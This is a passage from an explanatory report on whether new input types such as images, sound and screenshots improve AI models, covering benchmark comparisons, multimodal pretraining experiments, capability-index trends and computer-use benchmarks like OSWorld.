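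The gap varies between models. *TokenSwap* (2026) compares plain text with a mixture of text and images. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average with the mixture, while others often lost more than 15. Among the open models without such training, those trained with more computation had only slightly smaller gaps. *Reading, Not Thinking* reports that newer models have smaller gaps, so developers may be able to reduce the gap with better training.

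A picture of a sentence mostly tests whether a model can read. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) wanted pictures that people really use for reasoning. Their benchmark, *SEAM*, draws on four fields with an established notation in both formats. For chess, a model gets a string of letters and numbers or a picture of the board. For chemistry it gets a text code or a structural diagram, and for music a text notation or a printed score. For networks of connected points, which mathematicians call graphs, it gets a table of ones and zeros or a drawing of points and lines. The benchmark has 3,200 questions with four possible answers each, and the researchers tested 21 models. GPT-5, which had the highest average over the three conditions, scored as follows:

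| Field | Text | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.3% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 76.4% |
| Graphs | 79.1% | 68.4% | 99.9% |
| All four | 80.4% | 63.2% | 85.7% |

The better format depends on the field. GPT-5 did slightly better at chess when given a picture instead of text, but with pictures of printed music it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It gave the same answer to the text and picture versions of a question 62.7% of the time. If its errors in the two formats were unrelated, that figure would be about 53%, so the way it answers from text has less in common with the way it answers from pictures than one might expect.

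Tang and colleagues traced some errors to how the models split their input. In chess notation, "PP" means two neighbouring pawns, but a model may treat the pair as one token. In the drawings of graphs, some errors occurred where the edge of an image patch fell near a crossing of two lines. The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the chess positions with every piece as a separate token, which seems a clearer format. Its score hardly changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the clearer format helped but that the model had little practice with it. This fits the idea of usable information, since how well a format works depends on what the model has learned to read.

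### Adding a second format

The graph results in SEAM show a gain without new information. GPT-5 scored 79.1% with the table, 68.4% with the drawing and 99.9% with both. Even if its errors in the two formats were independent and it always chose the right answer when either format led it to one, it would have scored only about 93% with both. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 97.4% with the table alone, which shows that the table contained enough to answer nearly all the questions and that GPT-5 had failed to use some of that information. All three sizes of GPT-5 scored between 76.8% and 79.1% with the table and at least 99% with both, so a single difficulty with the tables might explain much of the gain.

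Adding a second format can also make performance worse. Claude 4.1 Opus fell from 97.4% to 93.6% on graphs when the researchers added the drawing, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 18 points lower on the CrossMath puzzles when it had the picture as well as the text. In the theories described above, an extra input never reduces the best achievable performance because a reader can always ignore it, but these models evidently couldn't ignore the picture completely.

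Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions that decide between help and harm in *Compose and Fuse*. They wrote simple logic problems, such as the fact "Bob is curious" with the rule "Curious people are purple", and asked what follows about Bob. The rules were always in text, but each fact could appear as a sentence, a spoken recording or a labelled diagram. They tested four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters (Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal) on 1,000 problems per condition. Guessing would give 25%. The average scores were:

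| Where the facts are | Spread over text, sound and image | All in text |
|---|---|---|
| The same decisive fact in all three | 90.7% | 96.4% |
| A different fact in each, any one of them sufficient | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| One decisive fact, with irrelevant facts elsewhere | 70.3% | 94.5% |
| Three facts, all of them necessary | 52.0% | 94.6% |

The researchers conclude that extra modalities help when they offer an independent way to reach the answer. Even then, they add no new information about the answer in Shannon's sense, because the sentence alone already determines it. The models gained 1.7 points because a second or third fact gave them another chance to find the answer. When the inputs repeated the same fact, the models scored 9.7 points higher than with the image alone and 10.9 points higher than with the recording alone, but lower than with text alone.

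The result for three necessary facts counts more strongly against rapid gains. Each input supplies a fact the others lack, so an extra input should in theory be most valuable here. Yet the models scored 52.0% when the facts were split across inputs, well below the 73.2% they reached when all three were in images, their weakest format, so poor vision alone can't explain the low score. Scores ranged widely, from 30.2% for Baichuan-Omni to 79.1% for Phi-4, and all the models are small, so larger systems may combine inputs much better.

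When the inputs contradicted each other, some models relied on the wrong one. Baichuan-Omni followed the image in 49.0% of cases, though it reasoned far better from text.

On the problems with one decisive fact, Wang and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the models by asking them to list all the facts first and then reason from the list. The models had effectively translated the images and recordings into text, which added no information but put the existing information in the format they used best. The researchers also improved Qwen2.5-Omni by making its first four layers spread their attention more evenly over the inputs.

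These results give some support to the view that existing inputs already carry enough information, since current models miss some of what they could use. But the gain from any one translation is limited, because once a model can use everything an input contains, recoding that input further won't help.

### Deciding which kind an input is

Whether an input is an extension or a translation depends on what the system already has and what question it is meant to answer. To classify an input, one therefore has to specify both before looking at it.

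The main test is whether someone with unlimited time could produce the new input from the old ones, without any other source of knowledge about the answer. If they could, the new input is a translation, and any gain comes from making information easier to use. If they couldn't, and the part they couldn't produce helps to answer the question, it is an extension. Many inputs translate some old information and also add something new.

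| New input | What the system already has | Task | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | The recording it comes from | Identify a bird | Translation |
| Spectrogram | A written transcript | Judge a speaker's mood | Extension |
| Screenshot | The text on the page | Solve the problem in the text | Translation |
| Screenshot | The text on the page | Find the right button | Both |
| Infrared camera | An ordinary camera | Find a person in the dark | Extension |

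A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on one axis, pitch on the other and loudness shown as brightness. Software computes it from a recording, so it gives a system that already has the recording no new information, and the usual kind discards some detail about the timing of the waves. It may still help a great deal if the system has a good image encoder and a poor sound encoder. A recording with 16,000 measurements a second contains no pitches above 8,000 cycles a second. If the spectrogram comes from a recording of the same bird with more measurements a second, it may show higher notes and so be an extension as well.

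A screenshot is harder to class because it can either add information or only translate what the system already has. For a mathematics problem in plain text, it only repeats the words, and the experiments above suggest that many models would do better without it. For a system that operates a website, it may show that a button is grey or that a warning covers half the page, which the text alone doesn't reveal. But if the system already has the page's full code, fonts and current state, it could in principle draw the page itself, so the screenshot would be a translation, though a very convenient one.

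A heat-detecting infrared camera records radiation that an ordinary camera doesn't. In the dark, or when a bearing inside a machine is overheating, no amount of processing can recover this information from an ordinary picture. In a sunny street, both cameras may show the same five pedestrians, so the infrared picture adds very little for counting them. The false colours usually used in infrared pictures are a translation that makes the readings easier for people to use. If a program estimates the infrared picture from an ordinary photograph, its output combines a translation of the photograph with what the program learned from other pairs of ordinary and infrared pictures. The output may correctly show a car bonnet as warm because most bonnets in the training data were warm, but it can't show whether someone has just driven this car.

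Nobody can run the test with unlimited time, but researchers can train models with and without the new input and see whether the performance gap closes as both improve. If it closes, the new input was probably saving work that a better model could do with the old input alone. If it persists, the new input may add information, or a better model may yet get the same information from the old input. Old medical recordings, for example, turned out to support predictions that nobody had thought to look for.

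## What training on images does to ability in other tasks

Several teams have compared models trained with and without images, partly to find out whether training on images improves a model at tasks that don't involve them. In most of these comparisons, the model trained on images also had more training in total and learned from the text of the captions, so a gain may not come from the images themselves.

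Three studies from 2026 make comparisons of this kind. One is the July study by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which has LeCun among its senior authors, added 520 billion multimodal tokens to 520 billion tokens of text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) started from 50 billion tokens of text and added up to 200 billion tokens of image data. In October, three of the July study's authors published a stricter test, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It gave both models in each pair the same words in the same order, but replaced every picture with blanks for one of them.

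| Study | Model with images (tokens) | Comparison model (tokens) | Total training equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, July | 250 billion text, 25 to 75 billion image-text | 250 billion text | No |
| Tong and colleagues, March | 520 billion text, 520 billion multimodal | 520 billion text | No |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, August | 50 billion text, 12.5 to 200 billion image data | 50 billion text | No |
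| Wu and colleagues, October | 250 billion text, 75 billion image-text | The same, with blanks for pictures | Yes |

The table lists only the main comparisons. Some smaller experiments in the March and August studies do hold the total equal.

### Mazes and maps in words

The July study covers six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. The models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Active parameters are the ones a single token uses.

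Training on images hardly changed average text ability. The largest text-only model scored 44.8% across sixteen text benchmarks, and its counterparts trained with 25, 50 and 75 billion multimodal tokens scored 45.5%, 45.2% and 46.0%. At 874 million parameters, the text-only model scored slightly higher than the one trained with the most image data (37.3% against 36.7%). Enlarging the text-only model from 874 million to 3 billion parameters raised its score by more than seven points.

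The exception was the text-only questions about mazes and maps, which come from a benchmark called SpatialEval. These are the final scores:

| Active parameters | Text only | With 75 billion multimodal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 30.2% |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| 590 million | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| 874 million | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 41.4% |

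The advantage grows from the smallest model to the fourth, nearly vanishes at 874 million parameters, and then returns. This only partly supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage grows with model size. The scores also fluctuate during training. The largest text-only model reached 40.3% after 225 billion tokens and fell back to 36.0% by the end, so the final gap partly reflects an unlucky last measurement. Averaging the last four saved versions of each of the two largest models still leaves a gap of four points, with the text-only model at 38.1% and the other at 42.1%.

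Scores on other tests changed just as much, though no one had predicted it. With the full amount of image data, the largest model gained more than five points on one coding benchmark and lost about four on a set of difficult reasoning problems. The spatial result is more believable because it has an obvious explanation and appears at several model sizes. But on this evidence alone, it could still come from the extra training or from captions that describe where things are.

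### The exchange rate between image data and text

The July study also measures how much image data helps a model predict ordinary text. Suppose a text-only model needs an amount of computation C to reach a certain loss on text. A model that trains on a mixture needs less text to reach the same loss, because the multimodal data does some of the work. Call the fraction of text computation it still needs Γ (gamma), and call the number of multimodal tokens per text token r. The mixed model then spends ΓC on text and rΓC on multimodal data, so its total is:

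(1 + r) × Γ × C

The multimodal computation, rΓC, has saved (1 − Γ)C of text computation. Each unit of it was therefore worth this much text computation:

(1 − Γ) / (rΓ)

Wu and colleagues fitted Γ for three mixtures. The last column below is arithmetic on their fit and not a figure they report.

| Multimodal tokens per text token (r) | Γ | Extra total computation | Value of one unit of multimodal computation, in text computation |
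|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 16.9% | 0.37 |

In the middle row, if the text-only model needs 100 units of text, the mixed model needs 91.5 units of text and 18.3 of multimodal data, or 109.8 in total. The 18.3 multimodal units replace 8.5 units of text, so each is worth a little under half a unit of text.

The rate falls more steeply than the averages show. Going from r = 0.2 to r = 0.3 adds about 8.7 units of multimodal data and saves only 1.6 more units of text, so each added unit replaced about 0.18 units of text. The rates are also sensitive to small errors in the fit. If Γ at the lowest ratio were 0.962 instead of 0.952, the rate there would be 0.40 instead of 0.50.

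The earlier estimate of a tripled data stock requires rates like these, but they can't be applied to it directly. A tripled stock would have two non-text tokens for every text token, nearly seven times the highest ratio in the July study, and the value of non-text tokens was already dropping in that study. At every ratio tested, a developer who cares only about predicting text would do better to buy more text, as long as there is more to buy.

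Another problem is that the whole saving might come from text rather than images. The multimodal tokens include the captions and web articles that accompany the pictures, and the models were scored only on the words.

### Replacing the pictures with blanks

The October experiment settles most of that question. For each of the six model sizes, Wu and colleagues trained a pair of models on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion of image-text data. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received the same meaningless vector in place of every image patch, so its input might be a long run of blanks followed by the caption "a dog asleep on a red sofa". Everything else was the same, including the amount of computation.

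The pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. Across the sizes and budgets tested, the model with blanks had a text loss between 0.095% lower and 0.128% higher than the model with pictures, averaging 0.006% lower. So the saving in the July fit very probably came from the words in the image-text data. If, say, half of the tokens in that data were words and the pictures contributed nothing, the words would have helped about as much as the same amount of ordinary text at the lowest ratio and three quarters as much at the highest.

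The slope of the curve also stayed the same. The researchers fitted the fall in text loss separately for the two kinds of model, and the exponent for computation was −0.198 in both. If images made text ability improve faster with scale, the October exponents should have differed. The July fit could not have detected a steeper curve because it assumed one exponent for all the mixtures.

The pictures helped a great deal with captions. Removing them raised the loss on text in image-text examples by about 3.4% at the smallest computing budget and 8.1% at the largest. In the fitted trend, this advantage grows by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in computation. Larger models clearly got more out of the same kind of picture within the range tested, but the advantage has to level off once the models with and without pictures both approach the lowest loss that their inputs allow.

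The experiment also gives the best evidence so far that what a model learns from images carries over to text. On spatial problems stated only in words, the largest model trained with pictures stayed ahead of the one trained without them for much of training in locating things, finding routes and planning a series of moves. Its advantage was less consistent in geometry, everyday physics and simple questions about how objects are arranged. The tasks with steadier gains require keeping track of where several things are while something moves. Captions can't explain the difference here, because both models read the same ones.

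A sceptic can still object that captions about missing pictures are poor training material that nobody would choose to use. In practice, the alternative to 75 billion tokens of image-text data is 75 billion more tokens of text, which could include route descriptions or written maze puzzles. The experiment shows that pictures improved spatial reasoning over the same data without pictures. It does not show whether other training data could produce the same improvement with less computation.

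### Plain colours help more than photographs

An odd result in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* is a reason not to read too much into small improvements in text prediction. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens each of web text and images, varying only the type of image. They used perplexity, another way to express loss, to compare these models with one trained on the text alone. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

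| Images in the other half of training | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

Training on rectangles of solid colour improved text prediction, while training on photographs made it slightly worse. The changes are small (similar models in the March study have perplexities of about 15), and each comes from a single run. But if photographs improved a language model by giving it information about the world, they should have helped more than the rectangles, which contain almost none.

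The extra tokens alone don't seem to explain the gain. In a control run, the model processed the images without learning from its errors on them, and the result was about the same as the text-only baseline. The researchers suggest that learning a second task helps the shared network, but that a difficult one also takes up capacity needed for text. This fits the results, but how learning a second task helps is still unexplained.

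Language has the same effect on vision. Adding any language improved the models' prediction of images, but made-up text in which every word was one letter repeated a few times helped most, more than ordinary web text. So some of the benefit to vision doesn't depend on what the language means.

### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that models improved on every group of questions about pictures when the image data stayed at 50 billion tokens and the web text was increased, up to 200 billion tokens. The gains were largest for questions that need outside knowledge and for reading text and charts. Adding captioned images to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered language scores. Training models to draw pictures made no clear difference to language.

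The models with the most text in that experiment had five times as much training as those with none, which alone could explain part of the improvement. Tong and colleagues report a fairer test, in which every model trained on 100 billion tokens. One model trained only on questions and answers about pictures. The others trained on 20 billion tokens of that material and 80 billion of captioned images, unlabelled video or plain text, and all of them did better than the first. The result for plain text agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that a model learns much of its visual reasoning from text.

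The tests may partly explain the asymmetry. Questions about a photograph are asked and answered in words, so a model with weak language will fail them however well it sees, whereas a question about history requires no vision. Tong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for image generation, where the usual tests check whether a picture matches a written description. But in the August study, more text also improved the prediction of images that came with no description, so the form of the tests can't fully explain the asymmetry.

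For text, the March results again depend mostly on the words that come with the pictures. Training on text plus unlabelled video gave slightly better perplexity on ordinary web text than training on text alone, although the August study found that video did slight harm. Text plus captioned images gave the worst perplexity. On a separate collection of notes, less like the training data, all the mixtures did a little worse than text alone. In a different set of runs, compared at 10^21 operations, adding images improved a conventional network's perplexity from 13.6 to 13.3 but worsened that of a mixture of experts from 12.0 to 12.3. These differences are poor evidence of either help or harm, because they are small and their direction changes with the design of the network.

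This is a modest result for a paper that opens by calling text "a lossy compression of reality". LeCun and his co-authors can fairly answer that perplexity on web pages is the wrong measure of understanding of the physical world, because the people who wrote those pages took that understanding for granted.

### Learning to navigate from general video

A task that needs physical prediction is a better test. Tong and colleagues gave their model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and had it generate the next view. To plan a route, software tries 120 possible two-second sequences of movements, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and keeps the five whose final view looks most like the goal.

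Doubling the robot recordings from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens improved the planned routes moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of unlabelled general video instead improved them more. Captioned images and even plain text also helped. In another test, the researchers fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of robot recordings. Performance was competitive at 1%, or about 2 billion tokens, and larger shares added very little.

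This supports the idea that a model with broad visual training can learn a new visual skill quickly, as V-JEPA 2 did with robot arms. Developers might then need fewer examples for each new task, which could matter a lot in robotics, where recordings are expensive. But the gain is still on tasks that use the new input, and the planner looked only two seconds ahead.

### Which concepts carry over

Knowledge does not always carry over, even between two visual tasks. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests this with computer-drawn scenes of simple coloured objects. Each model learned to answer questions about scenes and to draw them from descriptions. The researchers removed one concept from one of the two tasks. For example, a model might answer questions about yellow objects throughout its training but never draw one. All the models had the same amount of data and computation.

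Learning to answer questions about colours and shapes did not help the models draw them. For example, a model that could answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than a model that had never been trained on yellow. Learning to answer questions about size, number and position helped somewhat with drawing. Learning to draw barely helped the models answer questions, apart from a slight benefit for counting.

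The researchers then gave the models a short period of extra training that included the missing concept. Models that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never encountered it. Their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Training on one task had therefore helped the models learn the other, even though the first test showed no benefit.

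The same could be true of images and text. Most transfer experiments test a model once, right after initial training, so they would miss a benefit that appears only when the model later learns something new. Someone who expects large gains from new inputs could reasonably ask for more experiments that measure this later learning, such as tests of whether models that have seen pictures learn geometry or mechanics from fewer written examples.

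### Why late fusion can damage text ability

Early work made models trained on several kinds of data look worse than these results do. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan and colleagues ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data and models of up to 30 billion parameters. They added a term to the usual scaling law for how much two kinds of data help or hinder each other, and found that they compete less as models and datasets grow. Their 30-billion-parameter model of speech and text did clearly better than models trained on either alone.

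Developers have often found that a language model is somewhat worse at text after late fusion. The main reason is that the added training on images usually changes the language model's own parameters, which the model also uses for other tasks, such as writing code. If the new examples are mostly captions and short answers about pictures, the training doesn't penalise a change that makes the model better at captions but worse at code.

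Tong and colleagues measured how much caption text differs from ordinary web text. They turned 100,000 samples from each source into vectors that represent their meaning, then compared the average vectors. On their scale, where 0 means no difference, captions from the web were 0.196 away from ordinary web text and captions written by an AI model were 0.286 away. Training on the more distant captions harmed text prediction more but produced better answers to questions about pictures, so a developer who wants both abilities has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

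Developers can avoid the damage completely by freezing the language model and training only the connection to the encoder. Text prompts never pass through that connection, so the model's answers to them can't change. But the language model then can't adapt to images. Developers often compromise by keeping plain text in the training mixture. Native training does this from the start, which helps explain why average text scores stayed level in the July and October experiments.

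The effect of images on text also depends on the network's design. In one conventional design, words and image patches pass through the same layers and compete for their capacity. When Tong and colleagues gave each modality its own copy of the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13 with no extra computation per token. This change is larger than most of the effects of images on text described above. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also recommends separate feed-forward layers, but with shared attention, the part that lets tokens exchange information.

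Adding images late in training can also produce worse vision. The August researchers varied when training introduced images and found that models given them late relied more on patterns learned from language and learned less from the images themselves. They call this "vision laziness", and it is a plausible cause of some of the failures with diagrams described in the previous section.

### Images need more data as models grow

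Mixed training also gets harder to balance at larger scales. In the conventional networks that Tong and colleagues trained, the best number of text tokens grew as computation to the power 0.53, close to the 0.5 that the Chinchilla rule gives for training data, while the best number of image tokens grew as computation to the power 0.63. With a hundred times the computation, a developer would want about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much image data.

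The researchers calculate that, compared with a model of one billion parameters, a model of 100 billion would need 14 times as much image data per unit of text data, and a model of a trillion would need 51 times as much. In mixtures of experts, where the exponents were closer (0.59 and 0.64), the same calculation gives increases of only about 5 times and 10 times. These are long extrapolations from small models, but they suggest that images will make up a growing share of training data as models get larger.

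The July study found no such gap, with the best number of tokens growing at roughly the same rate for ordinary text and image-text data. However, Wu and colleagues scored their models only on predicting words, while Tong and colleagues also had theirs generate the images. Producing an image requires far more detail than describing one, so learning to do it may well take more examples.

### Larger models and longer tasks

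All of these models are small by commercial standards. The largest in the July and October studies has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, about 2% of the size of the largest training sets known in 2024. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that its main findings hold for models with 13.5 billion total parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is still well below the scale of a leading commercial model.

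A larger network has more room for both modalities, so competition between them should ease, as Aghajanyan and colleagues found. It may also learn more from pictures that helps with other tasks. In *More Than Seeing*, only the larger models began to complete long written plans, and even those often broke the rules of the task. If image training mainly improves the ability to keep track of a changing situation, the improvement should show in long tasks, which small models can barely attempt. Most of the text benchmarks in these studies, however, require a single short answer.

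Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, claims in its 2026 report on Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, that reinforcement learning on visual tasks also raised the model's scores on text benchmarks. If this holds up, it is full transfer in a system that people actually use. But a model that practises counting objects or reading charts also practises working through a problem in words and checking the result. An equal amount of reinforcement learning on written problems might have raised the scores just as much, and only a direct comparison could show how much the images contributed.

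We can also learn little from the experiments about inputs other than pictures and video. A model would learn less from text about signals that few people have described in writing, such as radar echoes. It would then have more to learn from the signals themselves, but fewer words to connect them to what else it knows.

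## What happened when released models gained new inputs

Public test scores for larger, commercial models go back to 2023, and many of these models have since gained the ability to take images, sound or video as input. If a new kind of input brings a lasting increase in the rate of progress, scores should have started to rise faster after the releases that added one.

### An index made mostly of text benchmarks

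The best available record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. It outlasts any single benchmark, which stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right. The index assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

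A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published results. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks AI agents could complete, as measured by the research group METR.

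Most of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* use text to test mathematics, programming or knowledge. About four depend mainly on images: GeoBench (working out where a photograph was taken), VPCT (predicting where a ball will roll in a drawing) and two versions of OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer. A few others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, include some picture questions. None of the 59 appears to test hearing.

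A gain in perception would therefore barely raise the index. Suppose a model improves by the equivalent of ten points on each of the four image benchmarks and not at all on the other 55. If every benchmark counted equally, its index value would rise by 40/59, or about 0.7 points.

The index also leaves out missing scores. A model that can't accept images has no GeoBench result, so Epoch AI calculates its index value from its other scores. This avoids an infinite jump when a score rises from zero, but the index doesn't rise just because a model becomes able to attempt picture tasks. The index is therefore a reasonable test of whether new inputs raise general ability, but it's a poor measure of how many new tasks they make possible.

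### Two record steps in 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which it had trained on text, images and sound together. GPT-4o raised the record on Epoch AI's index from 127.6 to 128.8, a gain of 1.2 points in 34 days. The uncertainty is much larger than the gain, with 90% intervals of 123.0 to 128.8 for the previous record-holder, GPT-4 Turbo, and 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo already accepted images, so the main new input was sound, which the index doesn't seem to test.

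In September OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They scored 135.8 and 136.6, above the previous record of 130.0 held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both accepted only text at launch, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet also accepted images, so the largest increase in the record since GPT-4 came from models with fewer kinds of input than the previous record holder.

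AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and the line rises by about 6 points a year. GPT-4o was 1.7 points below this line when it came out. o1-mini was 4.0 points above it, or about eight months of progress at that rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The later fit puts the new pace at 14 points a year. Epoch AI can't separate the possible causes because, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, used more computation on each answer and had models write out their reasoning. It doesn't list new modalities among the possible causes. The acceleration appeared in three of the four measures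 it examined, and those three are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. This fits Silver and Sutton's argument about feedback better than any argument that new senses speed up improvement.

There is little sign of faster progress before o1-preview came out in September 2024. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that set records in the months before it, were both below the old trend line. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, a month before GPT-4o, which could suggest that multimodal training contributed. But if that analysis used a line that could bend but not jump, the line would have had to start bending early to meet the much higher scores that came later.

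Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic's first family of models to accept images, is a better example for people who expect rapid gains. It scored 126.5 in February 2024, 8.2 points more than Claude 2.1 three months earlier. However, Anthropic was mostly catching up to GPT-4, which had already scored 126.2 in March 2023, when the public could give it only text. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI.

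OpenAI built a version of GPT-4 that could read images as well as text. The GPT-4 technical report listed exam results with and without vision, and the two were the same or close on most exams. This suggests that GPT-4's high scores did not depend much on vision. But most exam questions are in words, so the comparison would be weak evidence about tasks that require looking at something.

### Similar models with and without a new input

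Successive releases usually differ in budget, data and methods as well as in their inputs. One way to allow for this is to set models that gained an input beside similar ones that improved without gaining any. All the index values behind this table come from Epoch AI's data of September 2026:

| Earlier and later model | Input added | Gain in index points | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
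| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 90B | Images | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 27B | Images | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Phi-3 medium, Phi-4 | None | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.5 | Images and video | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 | None | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| o1-preview, o1 | Images | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | None | 6.6 | 0.8 |

The first pair comes closest to changing only the input. Meta made Llama 3.2 90B by attaching image components to Llama 3.1 70B and leaving the original weights frozen, so the pair can't show whether learning from images improves performance on text. It mainly confirms that adding image input barely affects a model's score on the index. Llama 3.3, a text-only model the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, gained more through better training.

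Google's Gemma 3 improved a great deal on Gemma 2, which accepted only text. But Microsoft's Phi-4 improved even more on its predecessor in slightly less time, and both Phi models have 14 billion parameters and accept only text. Kimi K2.5 improved slightly less than GLM-4.7, a text-only model from another Chinese developer, over almost the same number of days.

The table's strongest evidence that image input helps is o1, which could read images and scored 6.9 points above o1-preview. However, o1-preview was an early version of a system that OpenAI was still training. The text-only o3-mini also scored 141.5 about six weeks after o1 reached 142.7. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, using reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 without any new kind of input.

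These pairs are too few, and their scores too uncertain, to measure an effect of one or two points. The 90% intervals for the Llama models are about seven points wide. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that those who publish their models openly may do so more aggressively. Still, a general gain of ten points from adding images would be hard to hide, since Kimi K2.5 gained only 2.1 points in total.

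Adding sound and video input has had no clear effect either. Google's Gemini models have accepted both since 2024, a wider range of inputs than OpenAI's early reasoning models took. If a wider range made general ability grow much faster, Google should have pulled ahead. But of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. The comparison is crude because the companies differ in many other ways and the index has few tasks on which sound or video would help.

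General ability also rose while vision remained poor. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that leading models struggled until recently to read an analogue clock or count the objects in a picture, failures documented in 2024 and 2025. Between March 2023 and December 2025, the record on the index rose by almost 29 points. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 as the best model for tasks involving vision. Whatever improved its vision did not produce a visible jump in general ability. The model set a record of 162.5 on the index, only 0.8 points above the previous one and half a point above the trend line.

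### Models that read a computer screen

New inputs look more valuable when judged by which tasks a model can attempt. Much office software has menus and buttons but no convenient way to control it through text. A model that can see the screen and move the mouse can try to do the work itself, while a text-only chatbot may only be able to tell the user where to click.

Xie and colleagues created the benchmark OSWorld in 2024 to measure this ability. *Agent S* (2024) describes it as a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. An agent uses a keyboard and mouse to operate real programs, including a spreadsheet, a web browser, an email program and an image editor. Some tasks involve several programs.

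A model can receive the contents of a screen as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a structured description of the buttons, text boxes and other elements. Operating systems provide this tree for tools such as screen readers for blind people. Written out as text, the full tree usually exceeds a million tokens, according to *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024). A million tokens is almost 4,000 times the 256 that Gemma 3 uses for a picture. Xie and colleagues therefore kept only elements that were visible, that a user could operate, and that had a name, text or image.

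As with the web page discussed earlier, a screenshot here is partly a translation of the tree and partly new information. In an image editor, the tree may list the canvas as a single element without describing the picture on it. A screenshot shows the picture but not the exact name or function of an unlabelled button.

In the original OSWorld tests, agents completed only a small fraction of the tasks. Agents given filtered text from the accessibility tree did better than agents given only screenshots, and having both gave no clear advantage over the text alone. Screenshots were evidently harder for those models to use. *Agent S* used both, and added to the tree with separate text-recognition software.

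By 2026 the best agents completed most of the original tasks, and screenshots had become a standard input. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop computers, phones and websites, gives agents screenshots in its main setting and uses the accessibility tree only for ablations and other special tests. The aim was for the agent to see what a human user sees. Screenshots are also easier to use across devices, because each operating system builds its tree differently.

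OSWorld 2.0, which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues released in 2026, is a separate benchmark from the original OSWorld and has longer tasks. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) cites the two separately, and Epoch AI lists them separately in its index. A lower score on the new version wouldn't mean that agents had become worse. Scores on long tasks also depend heavily on whether unfinished work earns partial credit. If a task has ten steps and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will complete 90% of the steps on average but only 35% of the tasks. Mixing the two kinds of score on one chart could therefore show a large rise or fall even if the agents hadn't changed.

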